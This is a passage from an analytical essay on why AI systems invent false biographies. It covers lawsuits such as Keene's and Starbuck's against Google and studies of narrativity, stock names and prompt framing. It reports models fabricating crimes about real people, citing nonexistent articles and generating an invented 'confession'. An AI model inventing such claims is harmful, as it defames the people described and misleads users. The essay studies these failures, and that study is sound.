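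A story pattern might also have led the system to cast Keene as the villain. If a system merely mixes up two men on a page, it should sometimes describe Hall as a former FBI operative with a memoir. If it tends to cast whoever is in prison as the murderer, its mistakes should mostly be to call Keene a killer, not to call Hall a hero. The lawsuit can't show which explanation is right, because Hall would have little reason to complain about being called a hero. The television series doesn't offer an easy explanation either, because a system that copied its plot would make Keene the man who catches the killer.

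Keene's amended complaint, filed on October 14, 2026, alleges further errors. According to Bot Mutiny, Overviews in July and September 2026 called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and one added weapons to his drug conspiracy. Keene denies ever selling guns. These statements exaggerate his real past and have no obvious connection to Hall. The amended complaint also dates a statement about Butner to June 15, 2026, a year after the one covered by the ruling. If both dates are right, the confusion recurred, as would be expected if it came from a page that the system kept finding.

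Of the known cases, this one comes closest to overriding, because the correct biography was one click away. But the published accounts of the lawsuit do not show whether the same system describes Keene correctly when someone words the search differently.

On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed the claim to go forward for three of the four Overviews, excluding the one about drug trafficking. He did not decide whether Google had defamed Keene.

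### Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau is a journalist who reported on court cases for many years. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant with web search, described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had only written about. An article on heise online describes what seems to be the same case but attributes the answer to ChatGPT. According to heise, the chatbot mixed up Bernklau with the cases he covered. Neither article gives the question or the full answer.

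Bernklau's case differs from Holmen's because the crimes, courts and defendants were real, and Bernklau's byline was on the articles about them. The best explanation is that the system linked his name to the crimes, as in the example of Brellvik as a court reporter. The link might have been in the model's weights, or Copilot might have found his articles during the conversation and treated the byline as the name of the accused.

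Neither error requires a learned plot, since an association between names and offences could produce both. But court reports have a regular cast of judge, defendant, victim and witnesses, which doesn't include the reporter. A system that has only a name and a trial may assign the name one of these roles, the largest of which is the defendant's. An experimenter could test this with other people whose names often appear near crimes, such as judges, forensic doctors and defence lawyers. If models made them all defendants at similar rates, association would be enough to explain the errors. If models accused reporters more often than judges, who have their own role, the cast would matter too.

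Bernklau's case may also be an example of overriding. A model that has learned his name from hundreds of court reports may well answer "journalist" if asked his profession, but neither article mentions anyone asking it.

### Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over answers from three of its AI products: the chatbot Bard, its successor Gemini, and Gemma, a family of smaller models. The complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025) alleges that they falsely accused him of sexual assault, stalking, domestic violence, and taking part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, among other things. Judge Adams (2026) observes in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that Google does not contend that the statements are true.

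Many of the answers cited articles in *Rolling Stone*, *The Daily Beast* and other publications, sometimes crediting them to real journalists. According to the complaint, the articles do not exist, and the links led to missing pages or to a news site's general landing page. This suggests that the models generated the addresses rather than copying them from search results. Articles like these, with a headline, an outlet and a date, also belong to a genre.

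Some details would have been impossible given Starbuck's age. On October 17, 2025, Google's AI allegedly described how Starbuck, "then 23 years old", shot a man in the leg in February 2002 in a dispute over a parking space in Nashville. The story included a 9mm handgun, a felony charge and a guilty plea to a lesser offence. But Starbuck told the Daily Caller News Foundation that he was two years old in 1991, so he would have been about 13 in 2002. He would have been about 12 in 2001, the year Gemini gave for an assault conviction. A namesake might explain the ten-year error, but the complaint mentions no such person. The simpler explanation is that the model made Starbuck an adult to fit the story.

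The details about the invented accusers also changed between answers. Between August and October 2025, a woman called "Jessica" appeared in answers from five different days, each time with a different story or surname. In September, Starbuck had supposedly pressured "Sarah" for sex in exchange for help with her career. In October, "Jessica" was the one making that accusation, while "Sarah" accused him of trying to kiss her by force. The contents of the nonexistent *Rolling Stone* article also changed. By Shanahan and colleagues' test, such changes suggest invention. The type of story stayed the same: a man with influence, a young woman who needs something from him, and an article that exposes him. The settings came partly from Starbuck's real life, including his film work and his 2022 campaign for Congress. One answer gave his wife's correct name alongside the name of an invented nanny.

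However, most of the questions quoted in the complaint were already about a scandal. One was whether anyone had accused Starbuck of sexual assault. Another was how many victims he had, and Gemma answered that at least eight women had come forward. Others were about his presence in the Epstein files, the ages of the alleged victims and further details of the *Rolling Stone* article. The question about the number of victims and the requests for more detail assume that the crimes happened. A yes-or-no question about sexual assault is less leading, because "no" is a natural answer, but it still makes an article about sexual assault far more likely than one about filmmaking.

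The complaint includes "Who is Robby Starbuck?" only as an example of what someone might type. Its nearest example of a neutral request is an anecdote in which a woman told Starbuck that a member of her mothers' group had brought up a Google AI "biography" of him that mentioned assault allegations. The complaint does not give the prompt that produced it. A Google spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company was trying to find out which prompts would lead to such outputs, and that a creative user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading. The spokesperson also attributed most of the claims to Bard errors that Google had addressed in 2023. That explanation doesn't fit the lawsuit well, since all 22 statements at issue date from August to October 2025.

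Starbuck argues that Google designed its AI to harm people whose politics its executives dislike. He notes that Bard wrote arguments for executing him but refused to write similar ones about a Democratic politician. This is weak evidence, because it rests on two differently worded prompts and uneven safety training could produce the same contrast. He also cites a series of confessions by Gemini. According to *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Gemini generated text saying that Google had deliberately engineered the bias, that 2,843,917 users had received false information about him, and that Gemini hoped to expose the company's practices by disclosing this. A language model does not normally have access to a count of other people's conversations, so the precise figure is probably invented as well. The confession also has a plot, in which Google's executives are the villains and Gemini is the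 whistleblower.

For the statements whose questions are known, the best explanation is that the user supplied a false or leading premise and the model filled in the gaps. The rest could have the same cause, or the models could have connected a controversial public figure with the kind of article often written about such people. On July 24, 2026, Adams rejected Google's motion to dismiss the case and made no finding on whether the allegations are true. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck on why he sued Google* reports that Starbuck and Meta settled an earlier dispute over Meta's chatbot.

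### A warning and an answer together

The Georgia case *Walters v. OpenAI* shows that a model can state that it lacks information and still make something up. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document. According to the Keene ruling quoted by Reason, some replies stated that ChatGPT could not provide the information he wanted. It still produced the statements over which Walters sued. The journalist had previously received what he called "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the output as fact.

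The request was neutral in tone, but it called for a summary of a legal document rather than a plain answer about a person. Such a summary needs parties and often a claim of wrongdoing, so a model that cannot read the document can still predict what kind of content to include. This case might count as expressed uncertainty under Kim and colleagues' test, but it is still gap-filling.

The legal setting also makes it hard to tell whether the text follows a pattern from stories or from legal documents, which have plaintiffs and defendants even when nobody tells the dispute as a story. A false accusation in such a summary is therefore weaker evidence of storytelling than the lesson at the end of Holmen's biography.

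### Which answers become cases

Almost every well-known case involves a crime or a sexual scandal, but these cases are poor evidence of what models usually invent. Few people complain when a chatbot gets their university degree wrong, and many would not notice.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a model answers a thousand questions about strangers and produces 600 false staff pages and 50 false crime reports. If one in five people accused of a crime makes the error public, and one in 600 people with a false staff page does, there will be ten public cases about crimes and one about a staff page. Crimes then make up 91% of these public cases, although the model invented staff pages twelve times as often.

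A complaint from April 2024 is a rare documented example of a mundane error. According to noyb, ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI replied that it could block the data in answers to certain prompts but could not correct it. The error doesn't resemble a story, and it is the kind that Kalai and colleagues predict in their analysis of rarely mentioned birthdays. The case reached the authorities because an organisation that campaigns for data protection took it up, and a less prominent person, such as a technician, would probably not have found a lawyer for the same error.

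Lawsuits are an even narrower selection. In Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh counted two new lawsuits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts, a tiny number for products with hundreds of millions of users. Both concerned misrepresented sources rather than outright invention. In *Murray v. Alphabet*, by contrast, a Utah man claims that Google's system itself composed sex-crime allegations against him that appeared only in an AI Overview, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again*. The difference matters for whether the system made up a story, but a plaintiff has little need to prove which kind of error occurred, as long as the statement was false and harmful. People who sue also tend to have a public reputation and the means to protect it, and Starbuck alone accounts for two of the disputes.

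The surviving records are incomplete. Lawyers collect evidence that a statement appeared and that someone read it, but to reproduce the answer, an investigator would also need the exact model version, the company's hidden instructions, the earlier messages in the chat, the randomness setting and any pages that a search returned. In Holmen's case, the date and the link to the conversation are redacted in the public copy of the complaint. In Keene's, Google and the plaintiff disagree about whether a warning even appeared beside the Overviews. Adams could not tell what disclaimers Google had shown to users who asked about Starbuck.

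Even a complete record of one answer would fit several explanations. The answer Holmen received might have been the only crime story among twenty harmless inventions, or ChatGPT might have accused almost any unfamiliar Norwegian of murder. Someone could have tested this by asking the question in twenty new chats, then asking it about twenty other private people from Trondheim. OpenAI has since changed the system, so nobody can now run that comparison on the version Holmen used.

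## Whether false text is more story-like, and which stories models tell

If models fill gaps in their knowledge with stories, false answers should on average read more like stories than true ones. In the first study of this question, published in 2024, Sui and colleagues scored how story-like tens of thousands of chat replies were, using replies that other researchers had already checked for unsupported claims. The result is weaker than the abstract suggests. Public complaints can't answer the question, because people mostly complain about answers involving crimes and scandals. Other researchers have measured what kinds of stories models write when someone asks for fiction. Their findings help predict what an invented biography would contain if the model wrote it as a story.

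### The narrativity gap

Sui and colleagues scored the replies for narrativity from 0 to 1 using ELECTRA-large, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it. They trained it further on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or non-stories. The several classifiers they trained this way ranked a random story above a random non-story about 81% to 85% of the time on labelled test texts. They chose the one that seemed to handle dialogue best.

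They applied it to three collections of conversations. FaithDial contains 21,445 replies to people seeking information, and crowd workers labelled each reply by whether a supplied passage supported it. BEGIN is a smaller collection of the same kind, labelled by experts. HaluEval pairs 10,000 correct replies with 10,000 false ones written by ChatGPT. The table gives the mean narrativity of each group, with the number of replies in parentheses.

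| Dataset | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 (4,485) | 0.606 (14,108) | 0.518 (2,852) |
| BEGIN | 0.658 (1,019) | 0.612 (239) | 0.561 (1,139) |
| HaluEval | 0.655 (10,000) | none | 0.638 (10,000) |

Hallucinated replies have the highest mean score for story-likeness in every dataset, but the scores overlap considerably. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random hallucinated reply scores higher than a random true one about 65% of the time in FaithDial, 64% in BEGIN and 53% in HaluEval (50% would mean no difference). In HaluEval, the order reverses among the most story-like replies, where the top quarter of true replies starts at 0.768 and the top quarter of hallucinated ones at 0.759.

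Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of hallucination change with narrativity:

odds of hallucination = e^(0.368 + 0.631 × narrativity)

A 0.1 rise in narrativity, about the difference between the FaithDial means, multiplies the odds of hallucination by e^0.0631, or 1.065. If the odds were 2 to 1, they become 2.13 to 1, and the probability of hallucination rises from 66.7% to 68.1%. The effect is statistically significant because the sample is large.

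The text describes this regression as covering FaithDial and BEGIN, which together have 23,842 replies, but the table reports 43,842 observations, exactly the number in all three datasets. The intercept also suggests that the regression used all three. At the average narrativity of 0.62, the formula gives a hallucination rate of 68%, which matches the rate in the three datasets pooled. The rate in FaithDial and BEGIN alone is 83%.

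Pooling the datasets blurs the relationship because HaluEval's true replies are more story-like than FaithDial's hallucinated ones. A rough calculation from the published means and spreads suggests that in FaithDial alone, the odds of hallucination would rise by about 30% for each 0.1 increase in narrativity. The single coefficient therefore describes none of the datasets well. The pooled model's reported log likelihood is only about 0.2% better than that of a model that ignores narrativity. These results are not encouraging for using such scores to detect hallucinations, although that is a separate question.

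### Who wrote the false replies

FaithDial has the largest gap, but people wrote all of its original replies, so it shows that people tell more of a story when they go beyond their source. Annotators also judged the replies by whether a given passage supported them, not by whether they were true. If someone given a passage about dog breeds adds that her uncle's beagle once ran away, the reply counts as a hallucination even if it's true. By this standard, 87% of the human replies were at least partly hallucinated.

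The group of true replies is also a problem because it includes some that annotators had labelled "generic" or "uncooperative", presumably ones such as "That sounds fun" or "I'm not sure". These contain little story and few claims that could be false. The regression has no other variables, so it doesn't adjust for length, even though a longer reply has more room for both a plot and a mistake.

HaluEval does contain text by a fairly modern chatbot, but ChatGPT wrote its false replies in response to a request for plausible falsehoods. A writer who wants a false answer to pass as true has reason to copy the style of true answers, which may be why the gap nearly disappears in HaluEval. Equally, the gap in the other two datasets may be a feature of human conversation and have little to do with models.

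BEGIN is closest to the case of interest because some of its replies come from models that nobody told to make things up. But these are old models such as GPT-2, and Sui and colleagues average their replies with human ones. Separate averages for model and human replies would have been more informative than the other 41,445 replies.

None of the three datasets is about private individuals. The conversations are about general topics, and the people in FaithDial had a passage to work from. A model asked about Oda Brellvik has no such passage, so the result may not carry over to her in either direction.

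### The case for confabulation

Sui and colleagues use their result to defend confabulation. They argue that people use stories to make sense of incomplete information, so a model that does the same shares a valuable human habit. They cite research finding that a compelling story often persuades people more than a structured argument, and that telling the story of an illness can help patients recover a sense of control. They also list tasks where invention is welcome, including creative writing, legal analogies and the design of new proteins.

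To support the argument, Sui and colleagues used another trained classifier to measure coherence, or how well a reply fits the conversation. More story-like replies were more coherent on average. This regression has 65,287 observations, the earlier number plus the 21,445 FaithDial replies that annotators had rewritten to match their passages. Its pseudo R-squared, which measures how much narrativity improves the prediction, is 0.004, where 0 would mean no improvement. They don't claim that narrativity causes coherence, and they say that experiments with readers are needed to show whether anyone benefits from a story-like false answer.

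The defence is reasonable for a novelist looking for ideas, but a good plot can hurt somebody like Holmen, because the research on persuasion implies that it makes readers more likely to believe a false accusation. Sui and colleagues' evidence also concerns how a reply reads, and one that reads well can still do serious harm to the person it describes.

Later papers have built on the study more than they have repeated it. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested its central idea by switching off story-related parts of two models, with mixed results on FaithDial and BEGIN. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) adopted the term confabulation for an audit of invented scenes from her own life, but did not score the scenes for narrativity. A convincing replication would use unprompted errors by current models, match true and false answers for length, and include questions about people.

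### What models write when asked for fiction

Even if the gap is real, a narrativity score doesn't distinguish a story about a murder from one about a day at the beach. The plots of model-written fiction are better evidence of which stories models tend to produce.

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, compared Wikipedia summaries of 819 recent films with summaries written by GPT-4. GPT-4 worked from each film's genre and a disguised version of its title and opening situation. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis sorted 440 of the summaries into seven story arcs, which trace the hero's fortunes from beginning to end.

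The most popular arc among human writers was "man in a hole", in which the hero gets into trouble and out again. GPT-4 used it more than half the time. A steady fall ("riches to rags") made up 14.6% of the human plots and 1.3% of GPT-4's. The "Oedipus" arc, which falls, recovers and falls again, made up 9.3% of the human plots and 1.7% of GPT-4's, while a steady rise made up 4.4% and 13.0%. GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax too early, and its stories were less tense than the human ones, especially in the second half. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Tian and colleagues could only guess that training on human preferences had made its stories so cheerful.

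Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined this training directly in *Narrative Flattening*. They used OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers published versions from four points in its training: the base model, and the model after each of three successive post-training stages. In the first stage the model imitates example answers, in the second it learns from preferences between answers, and in the third it earns rewards for answers that a program can check.

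Li and colleagues gave each version the beginnings of human stories and compared its continuations with the real ones. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops where authors worked from prompts, and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and sampled five continuations per cut. A classifier then labeled each sentence by emotion. The approximate shares for *The New Yorker* were as follows.

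| Emotion of the sentence | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model writes melodrama, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because emotionally charged genres take up too much of the web text it was trained on. Post-training overcorrects, leaving the model further from human authors than before in its use of neutral sentences, but not in its use of conflict, where the base model's excess was larger. Sadness and warmth changed much less after the first stage, so the model's writing keeps some emotion.

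The stories also become more regular in other ways. Human authors linger on one subject and then jump to another. Li and colleagues found that the unevenness of these jumps was 8% below the human level in the base model and 22% below it after post-training. Variation in style between stories fell from six times the human level to about half of it. The final model also wrote much the same kind of continuation whichever of the three sources a story came from. The combined share of conflict and surprise differed between sources by 17.8 percentage points among human authors and by 3.3 in the final model.

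The base model received only the unfinished story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it, so the first drop partly reflects a change of prompt. Post-training seems to reduce drama in general, but an overshoot as large as OLMo's may be particular to that model. Li and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three other models, and the share of conflict and surprise fell in all of them. On *The New Yorker*, where human authors are at about 41%, Qwen ended at 38.9%, Llama at 35.3% and Gemma at 32.8%, while OLMo ended at about 20%.

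### Mild stories and violent accusations

A preference for mild, positive fiction fits only some of the conventions in false biographies. A fall followed by redemption is a "man in a hole" plot, and a closing lesson is compatible with a calm and tidy style. But ChatGPT's false claim that Holmen murdered two of his sons and went to prison follows a kind of arc that GPT-4 almost never chose. If ChatGPT had followed these models' usual plots, it would more likely have given him a failed business and then a happy second career.

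Differences in what the studies measured explain part of the conflict. Li and colleagues' classifier labels the emotion of a sentence, not the events in it. "A court sentenced him to 21 years in prison" describes a terrible event but may well count as neutral. Even with flattened emotion, a post-trained model could therefore invent a murder and describe it in the tone of a press release, as in the answer about Holmen. Tian and colleagues' arcs do concern events, though, so their result is still hard to reconcile with a general tendency to write about villains.

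Alternatively, a model's habits in fiction may not apply when it answers questions. Post-training includes many requests for stories, and it may make the model's stories pleasant without changing what the model predicts in a crime report. In the mixture of genres, the happy endings would belong to "story by an assistant", and a question about an unknown Norwegian might draw on a different genre. The base model's 47% share of conflict shows that pre-training supplies plenty of darker material.

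This could be tested with OLMo, because all four versions are public. Someone could ask each version about the same few hundred names that belong to nobody, and count the crimes, awards and ordinary jobs in the answers. If crimes became rarer with each training stage, post-training would be suppressing stories about villains, and the publicly known cases would be the ones it failed to suppress. The base model would need careful prompting, because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

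So far, the fiction studies count against the simplest version of the claim, that models falsely accuse real people because they favor stories with villains. The studies fit better with the idea that these accusations reflect patterns learned from news reports. They also fit the suspicion that most invented life stories are flattering or dull, and that nobody complains about them.

### Lighthouse keepers

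Models also have a very strong tendency to repeat particular details. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes 100 GPT-4 continuations of "Give It Up", a very short story by Franz Kafka. Each continuation may seem original, but the word "bakery" keeps recurring across them. Elements of the plot recur too, which counts of repeated words do not capture.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Most of the other common professions, such as clockmaker, baker and librarian, would suit a quiet village before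 the telephone was invented.

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and it was also rare in web text. They also searched the post-training examples for OLMo 3, whose training data is public. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories there contained any of the eleven words, though the share rose from 3.0% in the first stage of post-training to 8.0% in the second and 10.9% in the third. They speculate that post-training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, which would leave the lighthouse as a safe choice. They did not test this, and the other three companies' training data is not public.

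The result makes false biographies harder to predict from training data. A pattern in about 4% of the post-training stories can dominate what a model writes. Even an exact count of how often newspapers connect unfamiliar names with crimes would not be enough to predict how often a chatbot does so, because post-training might amplify the pattern or nearly eliminate it.

### Stock people

Models reuse the same names when they invent experts, much as they reuse lighthouse keepers in stories. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models from three companies for fictional researchers, authors and other professionals, using 30 prompts for each condition. When asked for one person, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Aris Thorne in 93%. The most common name from GPT models, Elara Voss, appeared in at most 23%.

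Sarah Chen is perhaps the best known of these experts, but the name was less common in tests than its reputation suggests. Brzozowski and Chung mention that the writer Michael Wagner noticed in 2025 that Claude often produced a "Dr. Sarah Chen" in examples of professional writing. In their own tests of nine Claude models, the name appeared in at most 13% of a model's answers (four out of 30), and three of the four newest models never produced it. They also cite a test by Jochen Voss, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred times for the name of a software developer and got Marcus Chen every time. Stock names evidently depend on the profession and the version of the model.

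Brzozowski and Chung's main claim is that the names come in fixed groups, such as Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen. The evidence is weak in Claude Sonnet 4, the model with the most such pairs. When asked for two people, it used her name in 60% of answers and his in 30%, so the two names would appear together in 18% of answers by chance, and they did so in 23%. Across all nine Claude models, however, the pair appeared about twice as often as chance would predict.

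Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. Two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time. Banning the most common names made the models repeat other names instead, many of which were not real names. The rate fell to 0.4% when the model proposed several sets of names and one was chosen using a running count of the names already used. The models' tendency to repeat themselves is therefore not limited to particular names. If the same is true of plots, a filter that blocks one false accusation may still let a similar one through.

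All these experiments asked for fiction, so nobody was misled, but the names also appear in text that claims to be true. In June 2026 the digital rights organisation EFF listed five nonexistent people, beginning with Sarah Chen, whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts on EFF's staff. After EFF contacted the site, the site published an article quoting an executive director who doesn't exist either.

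This looks like the effect of a genre prior, although EFF does not know how the site produces its articles. News reports usually quote an expert, often from an organisation with a relevant name. A system without a real quotation can name a real organisation it has learned about and give the expert one of its stock names. Sometimes the person is real too. An earlier EFF post, from September 2025, described a WebProNews article that quoted EFF employee Eva Galperin about a data breach in Sweden, although she had never spoken to the site. Such a quotation is a false claim about a real person that follows a convention of news writing but has no villain or victim.

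Brzozowski and Chung found a larger academic version: 1,655 records on Zenodo, a public research repository, that claimed to come from two journals that don't exist. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although they hadn't searched for her. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* connects these experts with the lighthouse stories through Elias Thorne, a character who recurs in fiction from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and is often a lighthouse keeper.

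Real people called Elena Vasquez and Sarah Chen certainly exist, and they can be wrongly credited with the papers and opinions of an invented person who has the same name. A search system that later finds the invented material could repeat it with a citation.

Stock names limit Shanahan and colleagues' test, as stock phrases such as "after a long illness" do. "Jessica", the recurring accuser in the answers about Robby Starbuck, could be a stock character in celebrity scandal stories, so her reappearance is no evidence that the model had learned about a real woman.

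### Agreement between models

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) showed why it may mean little when two chatbots agree on a surprising claim about a person. In the study, 13 models from four families wrote multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 academic subjects and marked one of the four answers to each question as correct. Other models then answered the questions without any further information. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the sacred texts of the nonexistent Zorban faith.

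In 54% of cases, the models chose the answer that the model writing the question had marked as correct, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Agreement rose to 86% when the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about its invented concept, although the answering model never received that paragraph. For questions about the details of invented short stories, agreement was 54% when the model had not written the story and 58% when it had written the story first.

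Some of this reflects bad question writing, since the marked answer in the second version was often the longest of the four. But always picking the longest answer would have scored lower than the models did, and three human researchers who tried to guess did much worse. Older models such as GPT-2 scored close to chance. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as their post-trained versions, so Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models' shared preferences come from pre-training.

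The experiment shows that models can agree well above chance on facts that do not exist, which is a good reason not to treat a second chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation. It does not show that two chatbots would both call Oda Brellvik a fraudster, because choosing the same answer from four options is much easier than independently inventing the same claim. The experiment used models from 2024 and did not include questions about people or news events.

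### Generated lives

Renze's audit comes closest to measuring what models invent about a real person. In 2025 she used ChatGPT to draft a gift book with an entry for each of 366 days, written as if by her. The models received a template, two sample entries with some facts about her, and a quotation for each day, but not her memoirs or other records. An AI system later compared the main scene in every entry with those records, and Renze decided four disputed points.

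The records confirmed the scene on only 12 days, or 3.3%. They contradicted it on 19 days. Most of the other scenes placed a real employer, person or place in an episode that the records did not support. Two other AI raters checked samples of 60 days and agreed with the first rater on at least 95% of them about whether the records confirmed the scene. An unconfirmed scene isn't necessarily false, since few people document every conversation, but the contradictions show that the models invented things.

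Several false claims recurred in the entries: that Renze has children, that she is an ocean sailor, that she had a larger role at the software company Evernote than she did, that she gave a speech in Antarctica, and that she was in a car crash as an adult (her real accident happened in her teens). A keyword search linked each claim to between three and five days, and these counts are upper limits. Earlier entries may have remained in the prompt while the models wrote new ones, so the repetition does not prove that the models would have returned to the same ideas independently.

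The recurring falsehoods about her suit an inspirational memoir, in which the heroine has adventures, a family and a setback to overcome. None of them makes her a criminal. The template asked for an anecdote and a lesson every day, and the models supplied them, so the high failure rate is weak evidence of how they handle plain questions. But the content does support the idea that genre determines what models invent to fill a gap, such as a sailing trip in a gift book or a conviction in something like a crime report.

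Newer models did no better with the same inputs. Renze tried GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 60 of the days, and the records confirmed none of their scenes. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records and an instruction to use only confirmed material, the records confirmed 10 of the 60 scenes. Even with a source, models seem to write a scene when asked for one, whether or not the source contains it. These results all come from one subject and one kind of book.

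Most studies of large numbers of AI-generated life stories examine bias in how models portray imaginary people. *A Tale of Two Identities*, by Venkit, Li and colleagues, examined how GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek 2.5 represent race in invented personas. Shomir Wilson, one of the researchers, told Penn State that current bots represent people from some backgrounds poorly. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, by Shieh and Monroe-White, analysed 500,000 outputs from five models, using open-ended prompts that did not specify a character's identity.

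The same method would work for false biographies. Researchers could ask a model plain questions about names that belong to nobody, vary the sex and origin that each name suggests, and count how often the answers contain praise, hardship or a crime. If the model attributed crimes to Norwegian names less often than to Nigerian ones, its choice of plot would depend on a stereotype as well as on the genre.

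## How the form of a request changes what is invented

If a genre supplies the plot of a false biography, requesting the same person's life in a different form should change the plot. An experimenter could ask for Oda Brellvik's life as a plain answer, an obituary and a magazine profile, all the same length, and count the invented crimes in each. No published experiment seems to have done this with real people. Liu and colleagues' paired prompts come close, but they concern unnamed characters and are used to study how models work internally.

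Renze's audit covers a real person but only one genre, so it can't show whether ChatGPT would also have invented children and an ocean voyage for her in a short factual answer. The few scenes her records confirmed mostly described facts she had often shared in public, such as joining Evernote as its eighth employee. This suggests the model was accurate where it had information, though some of that information may have come from the two sample entries in the prompt.

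The other experiments concern computer code, academic references and trivia. They show that the form of a request matters, but most of them change something else along with the form.

### Requests for a kind of document

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming requests based on something false or impossible, such as a software package that doesn't exist. The models invented code 54% of the time and refused 31%. Each request came in one of ten frames, six of which appear below.

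| Frame | Requests | Responses with invented code |
|---|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% |
| Modernising an existing service | 26 | 63% |
| Task set by a technical lead | 29 | 56% |
| Task with a deadline | 24 | 52% |
| Quick question | 30 | 44% |
| Question from a learner | 32 | 43% |

Invented code was 21 percentage points more common under the documentation frame than under the two question frames (95% interval 8 to 34 points). Dasu and colleagues think that models comply more readily with a request when it sounds like routine, already approved work. A genre prior would have the same effect, because documentation describes packages that exist and almost never mentions that a package doesn't exist.

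The size of the gap is uncertain. Each request appeared in only one frame, so the frames contain different tasks. Adjusting for task type did not change the order of the frames, but 23 tasks could still be unusually hard by chance. Comparing the highest of ten frames with the two lowest also tends to exaggerate the difference. The quick question included a note that a short snippet would be enough, and a shorter answer leaves less room for invention.

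The invented details do seem to come from a genre prior. When asked to use a nonexistent package called dotenv-vault-lite, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an installation command, usage examples and a security tip, all of which are standard in package documentation. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names, but invented code for 94% of the requests that named a plausible but nonexistent package from npm, a large public collection of JavaScript software. "Oda Brellvik" is also a plausible name, so a model couldn't tell from the name that she doesn't exist.

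Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, changed a single phrase in requests for academic references. Across ten models, the models invented 74.1% of the references when asked for "recent and influential" works and 55.0% when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. Every model invented more in the first case, by 12 to 24 points. But the two requests ask for different works, and the models may have known fewer of the recent ones because recent papers appear less often in training data. Both rates are also higher than the 41.7% that the study's totals imply for all references, so either other prompts in the study produced far fewer invented references or the figures rest on different counts.

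In Naser's control condition, the prompts covered the same topics without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal reference. The models added this feature of academic writing only on request. Biographies seem to work differently, because a plain question about Arve Hjalmar Holmen produced an answer with a villain and a closing lesson. The comparison is imperfect because a reply about climate science doesn't need references, whereas a reply to "Who is he?" has to contain something about the man unless the model responds that it has no information.

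### Longer answers

A magazine profile is usually longer than an answer to a question, and length alone makes a biography less accurate. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and changed only the requested length. An automatic checker split each biography into individual claims and looked for support in Wikipedia, then in Google results. The share of claims with support fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If a 500-word biography makes five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it contains almost nine times as many unsupported claims.

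Zhao and colleagues found that the main cause was the model running out of facts. They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts, using the same parts overall. Splitting the 400 words between "early life" and "career" raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.3%, and splitting them between "early life" and "personal life" gave a similar gain. The model apparently gives its most reliable facts first and fills the remaining space with guesses, even when the person is well known.

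The published example of such a guess is a mundane error about a date. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru added that he became chief justice of a high court in 2009, although the 100-word version had correctly dated his term from February 2010. Zhao and colleagues did not sort the false claims by content, so their study can't show whether longer biographies also contain more invented scandals.

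A model can also get a fact wrong in a long answer that it gets right in a short one. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš put 3,000 questions to 16 small models, first one at a time and then in groups of five on the same topic. For nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong in 73% to 78% of cases, more often both wrong. When only one was right, it was usually the answer to the question asked alone. Within the five-part answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth.

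In these cases, overriding occurs without any story. An experimenter who compared one-line answers about Marie Curie with full-page profiles would therefore find some overriding even if genre had no effect.

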